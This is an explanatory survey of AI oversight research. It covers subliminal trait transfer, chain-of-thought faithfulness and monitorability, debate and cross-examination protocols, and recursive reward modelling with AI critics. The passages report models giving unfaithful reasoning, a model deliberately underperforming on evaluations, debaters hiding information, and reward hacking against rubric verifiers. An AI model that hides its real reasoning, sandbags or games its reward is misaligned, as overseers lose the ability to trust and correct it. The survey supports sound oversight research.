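Ordinary prose can also pass traits from one model to another. Gisler and colleagues used a teacher model with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They kept only paraphrases that a second model rated as almost perfectly faithful, and removed any that contained words associated with dolphins. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than those trained on a neutral teacher's. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference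 was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions to the model) as the training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. However, Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation covers the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because those were trained through OpenAI's service and OpenAI doesn't publish its training method.

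How much this matters in commercial training is therefore uncertain. A developer who wants to guard against it will learn little from reading the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the reasoning used

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who knows the subject can often check whether the steps are valid by reading them. A chain is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Valid steps do not show that a chain is faithful, because a model can settle on an answer first and then write valid steps that lead to it.

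*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changes its answer when a hint appears, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint's influence in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer, so looking thorough is not a sign of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more to gain reward, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

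The researchers could detect the influence because they had answers to the same question with and without the hint. Someone who reads a single chain of thought doesn't have that comparison.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, and acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Faithfulness therefore varies widely between models, and the low figures for the two earlier models don't apply to all models. The figures also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

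An overseer who sees only the final answer has less evidence of what influenced it than one who also sees the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. The study identified mentions by keyword, so a mention doesn't always mean the model acknowledged the hint's influence.

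Reading a chain of thought also doesn't reliably show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by cutting chains off after each step and having the model finish the rest 50 times. The importance of a step *s* is

*A*(*s*) = P(same final answer, given the chain up to and including *s*) − P(same final answer, given the chain before *s*).

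One model's geometry solution included two steps that checked for a possible mistake and looked equally important on the page. The step about the problem's setup didn't change the probability of reaching the model's eventual answer, while the step about one point's coordinates found a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Capable models that judged the importance of steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable accuracy. Special training helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers and much less on those with right ones. The difficulty of judging a step's importance from the text is a problem for training methods that reward written steps.

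A chain of thought can help an overseer catch bad behaviour even if it is unfaithful, and may not help even if it is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore treat faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a given monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

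In one study, models looked for security flaws in code. Interfering with a model's internal representation of one reasoning step changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for interference in random directions. This is modest evidence that the step influenced the answer. Three AI judges then assessed the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. For one model, the judges gave the right grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. The judges accepted an analysis that blamed an overflow on embedded null characters, although the code couldn't fail that way. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained useful information that the judges failed to use.

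Li and colleagues got the opposite result with questions that included a false hint from a supposed expert. An AI monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model that controlled the effect failed. A university could use such a monitor to flag answers changed by a hint on similar questions, but it would have no good reason to present the chain of thought to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

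### What can replace reading

Records of how a text was produced are most useful when someone other than the AI system keeps them. For example, a document's editing history can show a student drafting and revising an essay over three weeks, which is unlikely if a chatbot wrote it. But a student could retype a chatbot's essay a paragraph at a time, so the history makes it more likely that the student wrote the essay but doesn't prove it.

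A digital signature can provide much stronger evidence of where a text came from. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single word makes the check fail. This gets around the same-text argument because the signed text carries a code that only someone with the secret key can produce. But the signature proves only that someone with the key signed the text, and they may have copied the text from someone else. A missing signature proves little because anyone can delete a signature. A watermark, a slight bias in a model's choice of words, is harder to remove. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes one that persisted even in a student model trained on the watermarked text.

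Access to a model's internals can reveal traits that reading the data would miss. Egan and colleagues had a teacher model with a favourite animal produce datasets for several unrelated tasks. They trained a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and recorded how its parameters changed. The skills learned varied from task to task, but the trait shifted every copy's parameters in much the same direction. The direction *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is a matrix describing how the changes vary, gives most weight to whatever is consistent. When the researchers amplified this direction, the model began mentioning the animal in answers about other things, so they could identify the trait without knowing it in advance. The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, and someone has to interpret it. The test covered only animal preferences in one small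 model.

Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity have helped find behaviours that researchers had planted, but they have been less useful for explaining everyday behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of three such tools improved the agent's predictions over the transcript alone. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some hidden flaws in trained models are provably undetectable by any practical test.

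Repeated trials can identify a cause of an error without access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues studied an error by Gemma-3-27B about a short function for generating random numbers. The model gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names evidently caused the error. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

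The same approach can show that a model is holding back. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test when told that a high score will delay its release, and 85% otherwise. The evaluator then knows that the model could have done better than 60%. If it scores 60% both times, it may lack the ability, or it may be holding back in both cases. A model that can work out what the evaluator is testing for could deliberately keep both scores low, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that overseers can't rely on behaviour to learn facts that an AI might hide.

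## Debate and cross-examination

A model's answers about a text it produced can help to show whether the text is right, even though its account of how it produced the text may be worthless. An overseer who can't read a whole 500-page argument can still pick a doubtful step, ask the model for the evidence and check it. She then has to judge how strongly one good answer supports the rest of the argument.

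Complexity theorists study this problem with *interactive proofs*, in which a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* it doesn't have to trust. The verifier should, with high probability, accept a true claim if the prover is honest (completeness) and reject a false one whatever strategy the prover uses (soundness).

### Questioning one model

Suppose an AI writes a conference schedule and claims that it meets all 50 requirements on the organiser's list, but it breaks one of them. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries and compares them with her own records. If she picks "Lee's sessions don't overlap" and the entries show a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, nothing the AI writes can rescue the schedule. Each check misses the broken requirement with probability 49/50, so the schedule survives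 150 checks with probability

(49/50)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a bad schedule breaks only one requirement, reducing the risk of missing it to 5% with random checks takes about three times as many checks as going through the list once. Random checks are more useful when a false claim must have many flaws. If every bad schedule broke a tenth of its requirements, 29 random checks would be enough for the same 5% risk, whether the list had 50 requirements or 5,000.

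Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to reviewers who make mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she gets wrong, so it passes one round with probability at most

*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The reviewer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/*p* each time the claim passes a round, and rejects the claim at the first failure. Here *p* is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes a round. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk she will take of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the score doesn't grow on average, because each round multiplies it by 1/*p* with probability at most *p* and otherwise sets it to zero. A score that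 starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has a probability of at most *δ* of ever reaching 1/*δ*. This holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked so far.

The other error is rejecting a true claim. If an honest AI answers adequately with probability at least *a* in each round, a true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. Adding checks therefore lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but raises the risk of rejecting a true one. In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, *q* = 1/2. If *c* = 0.95 and *a* = 1, a wrong product passes five checks at most 4% of the time, and a correct one passes at least 77% of the time. For ten checks, these bounds are 0.2% and 60%.

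Zhang and colleagues show that the organiser can follow up on suspicious answers if she reserves a fixed share of her questions for random checks. If she reserves half and never makes a mistake, she needs about 300 passed checks for a 5% risk, compared with 149 if every question is random. Her follow-up questions may expose the conflict much sooner, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that.

Several small checks can also be more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five Freivalds checks for the same total effort. They aim for at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a correct one.

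| Review | Reliability needed per check | Reliability assumed per check | Highest risk of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 95.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 98.9% | 99.1% | 3.3% | 91.1% |

In general, *n* small checks meet both targets if the reviewer carries out each one correctly with probability at least

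max{(1 − *δ*^(1/*n*))/(1 − *q*), (1 − *γ*)^(1/*n*)/*a*},

where *γ* is the acceptable risk of rejecting a true claim. In the example, *a* is 0.99 for the small checks. Each small check has to be more reliable than the large one, since a correct product must survive all five, and the reviewer has only a fifth of the effort to spend on it. Splitting the work therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier. Zhang and colleagues assumed the reliabilities instead of measuring them, and when they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it met both targets too.

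The guarantees don't apply when one language model questions another freely, without prescribed checks. In conversations of this kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without revision, and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku may not have known enough about the harder questions to tell which parts of an answer to challenge.

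### Two debaters and a judge

An opponent can search for errors that a random check might miss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate* as a way to train AI systems. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

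In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can evaluate each one after hearing it. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration about beaches and weather, and a debater who abandons that line for a new suggestion loses.

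A short debate can settle a very long argument. Suppose Alice claims that a million invoices add up to $83 million. She gives a total for each half of the pile, and the judge confirms that the two totals add up to $83 million. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 of Bob's choices lead to a single invoice, which the judge reads. If Alice's figures are all correct, Bob can't win whichever halves he picks.

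Irving and colleagues express the power of debate as a theorem. Replace the human judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time. With optimal play, Alice can defend the answer "yes" to a question *q* exactly when

there is an *x_0* such that for every *x_1* there is an *x_2* … such that *H*(*q*, *x_0*, *x_1*, …) accepts,

where Alice chooses the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. With only Alice's first statement, this is the definition of a short witness. With polynomially many turns, debate can decide every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice can't judge a single professional move but can count the score at the end.

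The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes about the final statement. Training has to produce something close to perfect play. For real debates, Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test. They worry that people may side with the debater who says what they already believe.

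### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In their simplest method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, where each step combines two earlier values or inputs. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its result and its two inputs, which takes

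log₂(*s*) + 3

bits for a computation with *s* steps. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, so no method can do much better when the computation isn't far longer than its input. These figures leave out the work of understanding a claim in ordinary language, where a single step may contain several unfamiliar terms.

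### Bringing in human judgement and outside data

Computer scientists have known since 1990 that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE, provided the verifier has an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. Nobody has such a description of how people decide whether a contract clause is fair, so debate about questions like this needs two provers.

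Theorists represent such judgements by an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. An oracle can also stand for a search engine or a sensor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses one to model a computation of *T* steps that sometimes depends on human judgement. The paper also drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T* and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

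In the protocol's *cross-examination*, the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a debater that don't see each other's answers, which makes it harder for a lying debater to adapt its story to each question. During training, the debaters use what they already know about human judgement to predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, the debate can run without people, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

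People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to estimate how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in the study, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

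Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long analysis. The protocol therefore requires a limit *K* on how sensitive the conclusion is to the human answers. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion may shift by at most *K* points. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute then grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the analysis. But with the constants in the published proof, that number is about 20 million even for *K* = 1, because the judge has to measure the raters' opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. Those constants were not chosen with a practical trial in mind.

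The protocol also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check with enough time. An AI that reaches a correct conclusion in some other way can't use the protocol to defend it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The million invoices were easy for Bob because he could add up each half and see which total was wrong. In other arguments, he can't locate the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice argues that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. The range is halved again each round, so he has to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row, and after one wrong guess Alice is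 defending a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano found a version of this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges (*Debate update*, 2020). They improved the rules several times, but a dishonest debater could often still make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution. In the example about primes, a sensible judge would let Bob present the quick test instead, but a false argument about economic policy may have no such test. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which Bob suspects an error he can't find, because Bob could say the same about a sound one.

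The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's task, to keep the efficiency of examining only one claim. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a claim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low.

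In a simplified version of the example about primes, Alice divides the range into 1,000 parts and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99.9%, which implies that about one part does contain a divisor and contradicts Alice's conclusion. To win, Alice would have to name a part where 99.9% is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the divisor is either. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw to avoid losing.

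Some correct arguments lose under this protocol as well. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 1,000 claims, all of them true. Bob can again give each one a probability of 99.9%, which is too close to 100% for Alice to exploit the difference reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. They consider this requirement reasonable for human judgement, which is rarely accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. Even without stability, an honest Bob can defeat false arguments using about as much computation as Alice, though this is guaranteed only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

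### How stable an argument has to be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how the amount of checking needed depends on stability. Suppose people would accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it were sound and supported it. Alice claims that 66 meet both conditions. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. He doesn't need to know which papers are bad, so Alice gains nothing by making them hard to find.

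If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one bad paper among those 50 would overturn the majority. Someone who checked one of the 50 at random might find it only one time in 50. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Alice loses if Bob shows that the argument is this sensitive to a single error, even if nobody has found one.

They measure sensitivity by a number *ρ*, for which Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/*ρ* when he samples in the best way. For the 66 papers, *ρ* is about 4. If Alice has to defend the chosen claim by splitting it up again, and this happens *d* times before a person judges the last claim, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least

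1/*ρ*ᵈ.

For *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, a single debate has a 1/64 chance of catching the error. A judge who repeats the debate 191 times, making one judgement each time, has a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim is split into 99 parts three times, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ human judgements. If every one of 99 claims is necessary, *ρ* is 99 and the saving in human judgements disappears. The same is true of long chains of reasoning in which a single false step ruins the conclusion, so debate about them still depends on Bob being able to find that step.

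The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than the 2025 protocol. They hold for each question rather than only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

### Doing without the opponent

Debate fails if Bob is no better than the judge at finding the flaw, or if he doesn't point it out. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful. The two models that accepted the same 24 faulty dossiers would have been poor opponents in a debate.

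Chen and colleagues show that a single prover can be enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. The prover supplies an answer to every query the computation would have made to the oracle. If the final result is wrong, more than a fraction *ε* of those answers must be wrong, so the verifier can catch the error by checking a sample of roughly 1/*ε* of them. The verifier must also prevent the prover from changing its answers after learning which ones will be checked, and much of the mathematics deals with that.

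Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional slips, but not with mistakes that most people make. They also give a method for oracles that follow a simple algebraic formula, which suits some databases better than it suits human opinion. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out an efficient single-prover method that works for every computation with an oracle, because a result may depend on each answer being right.

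*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by rewinding the model, which overseers can't do with people. A developer can save a model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. The model answers each question with no record of the others, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together. In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed about 76 oracle queries, while the largest computation would have needed 67 million. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only when the computation needed more than about seven million queries. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the developer doesn't restore, as agents with access to files or the internet often can.

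### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels chosen this way, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to name a digit at the start and keep to it, and without that rule the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

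The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and random pixels were an easy baseline to beat, since a player who was trying to help chose half of the debate's pixels. A later version of the game compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. As the models became more capable, judges did worse with consultancy but about as well as before with debate. Even so, debate barely beat combining the judge's verdicts over many random selections of pixels.

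Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate in language, with people as debaters. The debaters had read a long story and could show the judge short quotations from it, while the judge had only the question and the two possible answers. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, an opponent can quote a passage that a consultant would leave out. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

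Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. The judges never read the story. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, which describes an attempt to repeat the experiment, explains that this gap in knowledge was meant to represent an AI that surpasses its human overseers. Quanta Magazine reports that Michael's group later trained AI debaters to win, which further improved the accuracy of non-expert judges.

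A judge who hasn't read a story learns a lot from the debaters' quotations, so part of debate's improvement over unaided judging would occur even if the debaters didn't argue. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding tasks where the judge had the same material as the debaters. Debate beat unaided judging when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same material. Debate's advantage over consultancy was more consistent, partly because a consultant can hide evidence or reasoning whether or not the judge has the text.

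In debates without a hidden text, more recent models do better, but only with a capable enough judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, and found that it improved on consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. In these pairs the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters, so the results don't show whether debate works across the larger gaps that worry safety researchers.

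Trials with human judges also address the worry that people believe what they want to hear. In one, judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and debate improved their accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with consultancy. The gain on COVID-19 claims was as high as 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs. Sceptical judges who had started with the wrong answer gained less, at 4.7%.

### Which properties a debate can settle

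Debate is most useful for long derivations and for flaws that are hard to notice but easy to confirm. The engineering manager, for example, might never think to ask how long it takes to retrieve an archived order, but an opponent with that information has a reason to point out that it takes twelve hours.

Debate can also reduce a large check to a small one that needs outside facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a dispute about a complicated code change. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value, and Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes a call to a software library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed, which requires access to the company's systems but not an understanding of the code.

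Debate can't settle a question that depends on an outside fact nobody can produce. Irving and colleagues give the example of a tossed coin that nobody reveals. Two debaters can argue over whether it landed heads, but the judge has no basis for believing either. Similarly, the judge can't determine the vendor's real storage price until one of the debaters produces the price list. Debate can improve a forecast of the company's savings over three years, because Bob may find a contradiction or a cost that Alice left out, but neither debater can show the judge the outcome.

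The judge also cannot verify the claim "I ran the tests" without a trustworthy log, because Bob may have no more evidence than the judge about whether Alice ran anything. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information about something the judge never asked about.

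## Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling gives the judge an assistant whose only purpose is to help her evaluate, whereas debate gives her two models that are each trying to win. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It extends the reward modelling used in RLHF, where a second model learns to predict people's judgements.

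### Building up from judgements people can make

The procedure starts with a task that people can judge without help. They train a first model, *A_1*, on those judgements. At each later step *k*, they use the previous model, *A_k−1*, to help them judge the outputs of a new model, *A_k*, which does harder work, and they train *A_k* on these assisted judgements. For example, the previous model might summarise data or solve a smaller problem that the person has split off.

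In one of the paper's examples, developers want a model to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would be far too slow, so they first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these tasks, so they can judge whether an assistant does them well. A person then rates each novel with the assistants' help, and the developers use the ratings to train the novel-writing model.

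Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of recursive reward modelling on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. People could judge the results quickly without reading the whole book, and about 5% of the final summaries were as good as human ones. But someone who reads only the section summaries can't tell if one of them left out an important detail, such as the murderer's alibi.

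### Is evaluating easier at every level?

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This has to hold at every level, because *A_k−1* can help judge *A_k*'s work only if helping is simpler than doing the work. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception. If an AI answers "no" when asked whether a merger would break competition law, checking the answer takes as much legal work as reaching it. Checking usually becomes easier than answering if the AI also has to explain its answer, since following a legal argument is easier than finding one.

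Cryptography relies on exceptions to the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. As Leike points out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether scrambled data contains one.

An assistant can help a great deal with checking the patch in the database memo, because finding an order that the patch loses might take a day, while confirming the loss takes a minute. It can help less with the memo's three-year forecast, because judging whether the company will save $250,000 takes the same knowledge of future prices and order volumes as making the forecast.

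### What an AI critic changes

The simplest assistant is a critic, a model that reads an output and points out flaws. The overseer then only has to confirm a flaw, not find it, and can often do so by inspection. A critic is less useful when it finds no flaws. If it misses a fifth of flawed programs, finding no flaws in a program reduces the odds that the program is flawed by at most a factor of five. The overseer also can't tell from that result how often the critic misses flaws.

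Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to critique summaries that answered a question about a passage. They asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques.

Some of those extra flaws could have been spurious, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. Other people found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the critic didn't noticeably increase the share of bad criticisms. However, many of the extra flaws were minor, and the task wasn't very hard for people.

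Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model reports the flaws it can recognise. They trained the same model to say whether an answer had a flaw and to describe one. They then chose between two answers to the same question, first by the model's yes-or-no score and then by how severe people judged the described flaws to be. If the score picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words.

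The score did better than the written critiques on the summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On the summaries, the gap was about the same for large and small models. Some of that gap may not come from hidden knowledge of flaws, since a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is poor without having found any flaw for the overseer to confirm.

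In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to real programming tasks. They paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

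The critic also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but raised fewer false alarms. Longer lists of complaints contained more real bugs and more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training.

They also ran the critic on training answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three-quarters of its warnings didn't reveal a serious problem.

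The inserted bugs were important for training the critic as well as testing it. Even at this first level of the recursion, training worked best when someone already knew of a bug in the code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no description of a known bug.

### Critics of critics

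The next level is to check the critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that looks for errors in them. A further check, called meta-verification, judges whether the reported errors are real, and it greatly reduced the number of errors the verifier invented. Proofs suit this method because a reader can confirm a faulty step from the text alone.

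People can also benefit from several levels of criticism. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions to 32 people. Some answered directly. Others saw two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people saw two critiques as well as the original answers, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. A majority vote among seven first answers, which took about as much effort as the third level, reached 86%.

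The results were less clear when an AI model wrote the answers and critiques and people judged only the top level. Accuracy fell at the third level in three of four settings, but only by one to three questions out of 64, which could easily be chance. Models did much worse than people when they carried out the whole procedure themselves. On questions it often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time after seeing one right and one wrong response, and 1.1% of the time after seeing two wrong ones. This model is small and old, but its results show how a critic can repeat the errors it is supposed to catch.

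*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses four games to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each trusted model supervised a stronger one, which then became the next overseer. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, a measure of skill used in chess, the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time in a game about finding backdoors in code. The rates are lower for stronger systems.

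### Rubrics as a way of splitting up a judgement

Developers have recently begun to train models on open-ended questions with *rubrics*, which split one judgement into many. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a particular question, such as "mentions that the drug can cause bleeding". A model called the verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If every weight is positive, the reward is

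*R* = (*w_1* *g_1* + … + *w_d* *g_d*)/(*w_1* + … + *w_d*),

where *w_i* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *g_i* is 1 if the verifier considers it met and 0 otherwise.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models this way and compared the verifier's decisions with those of three frontier models. With a weak verifier on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly awarded credits early in training and 65% at the end. The most common mistake was to award credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger verifier, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

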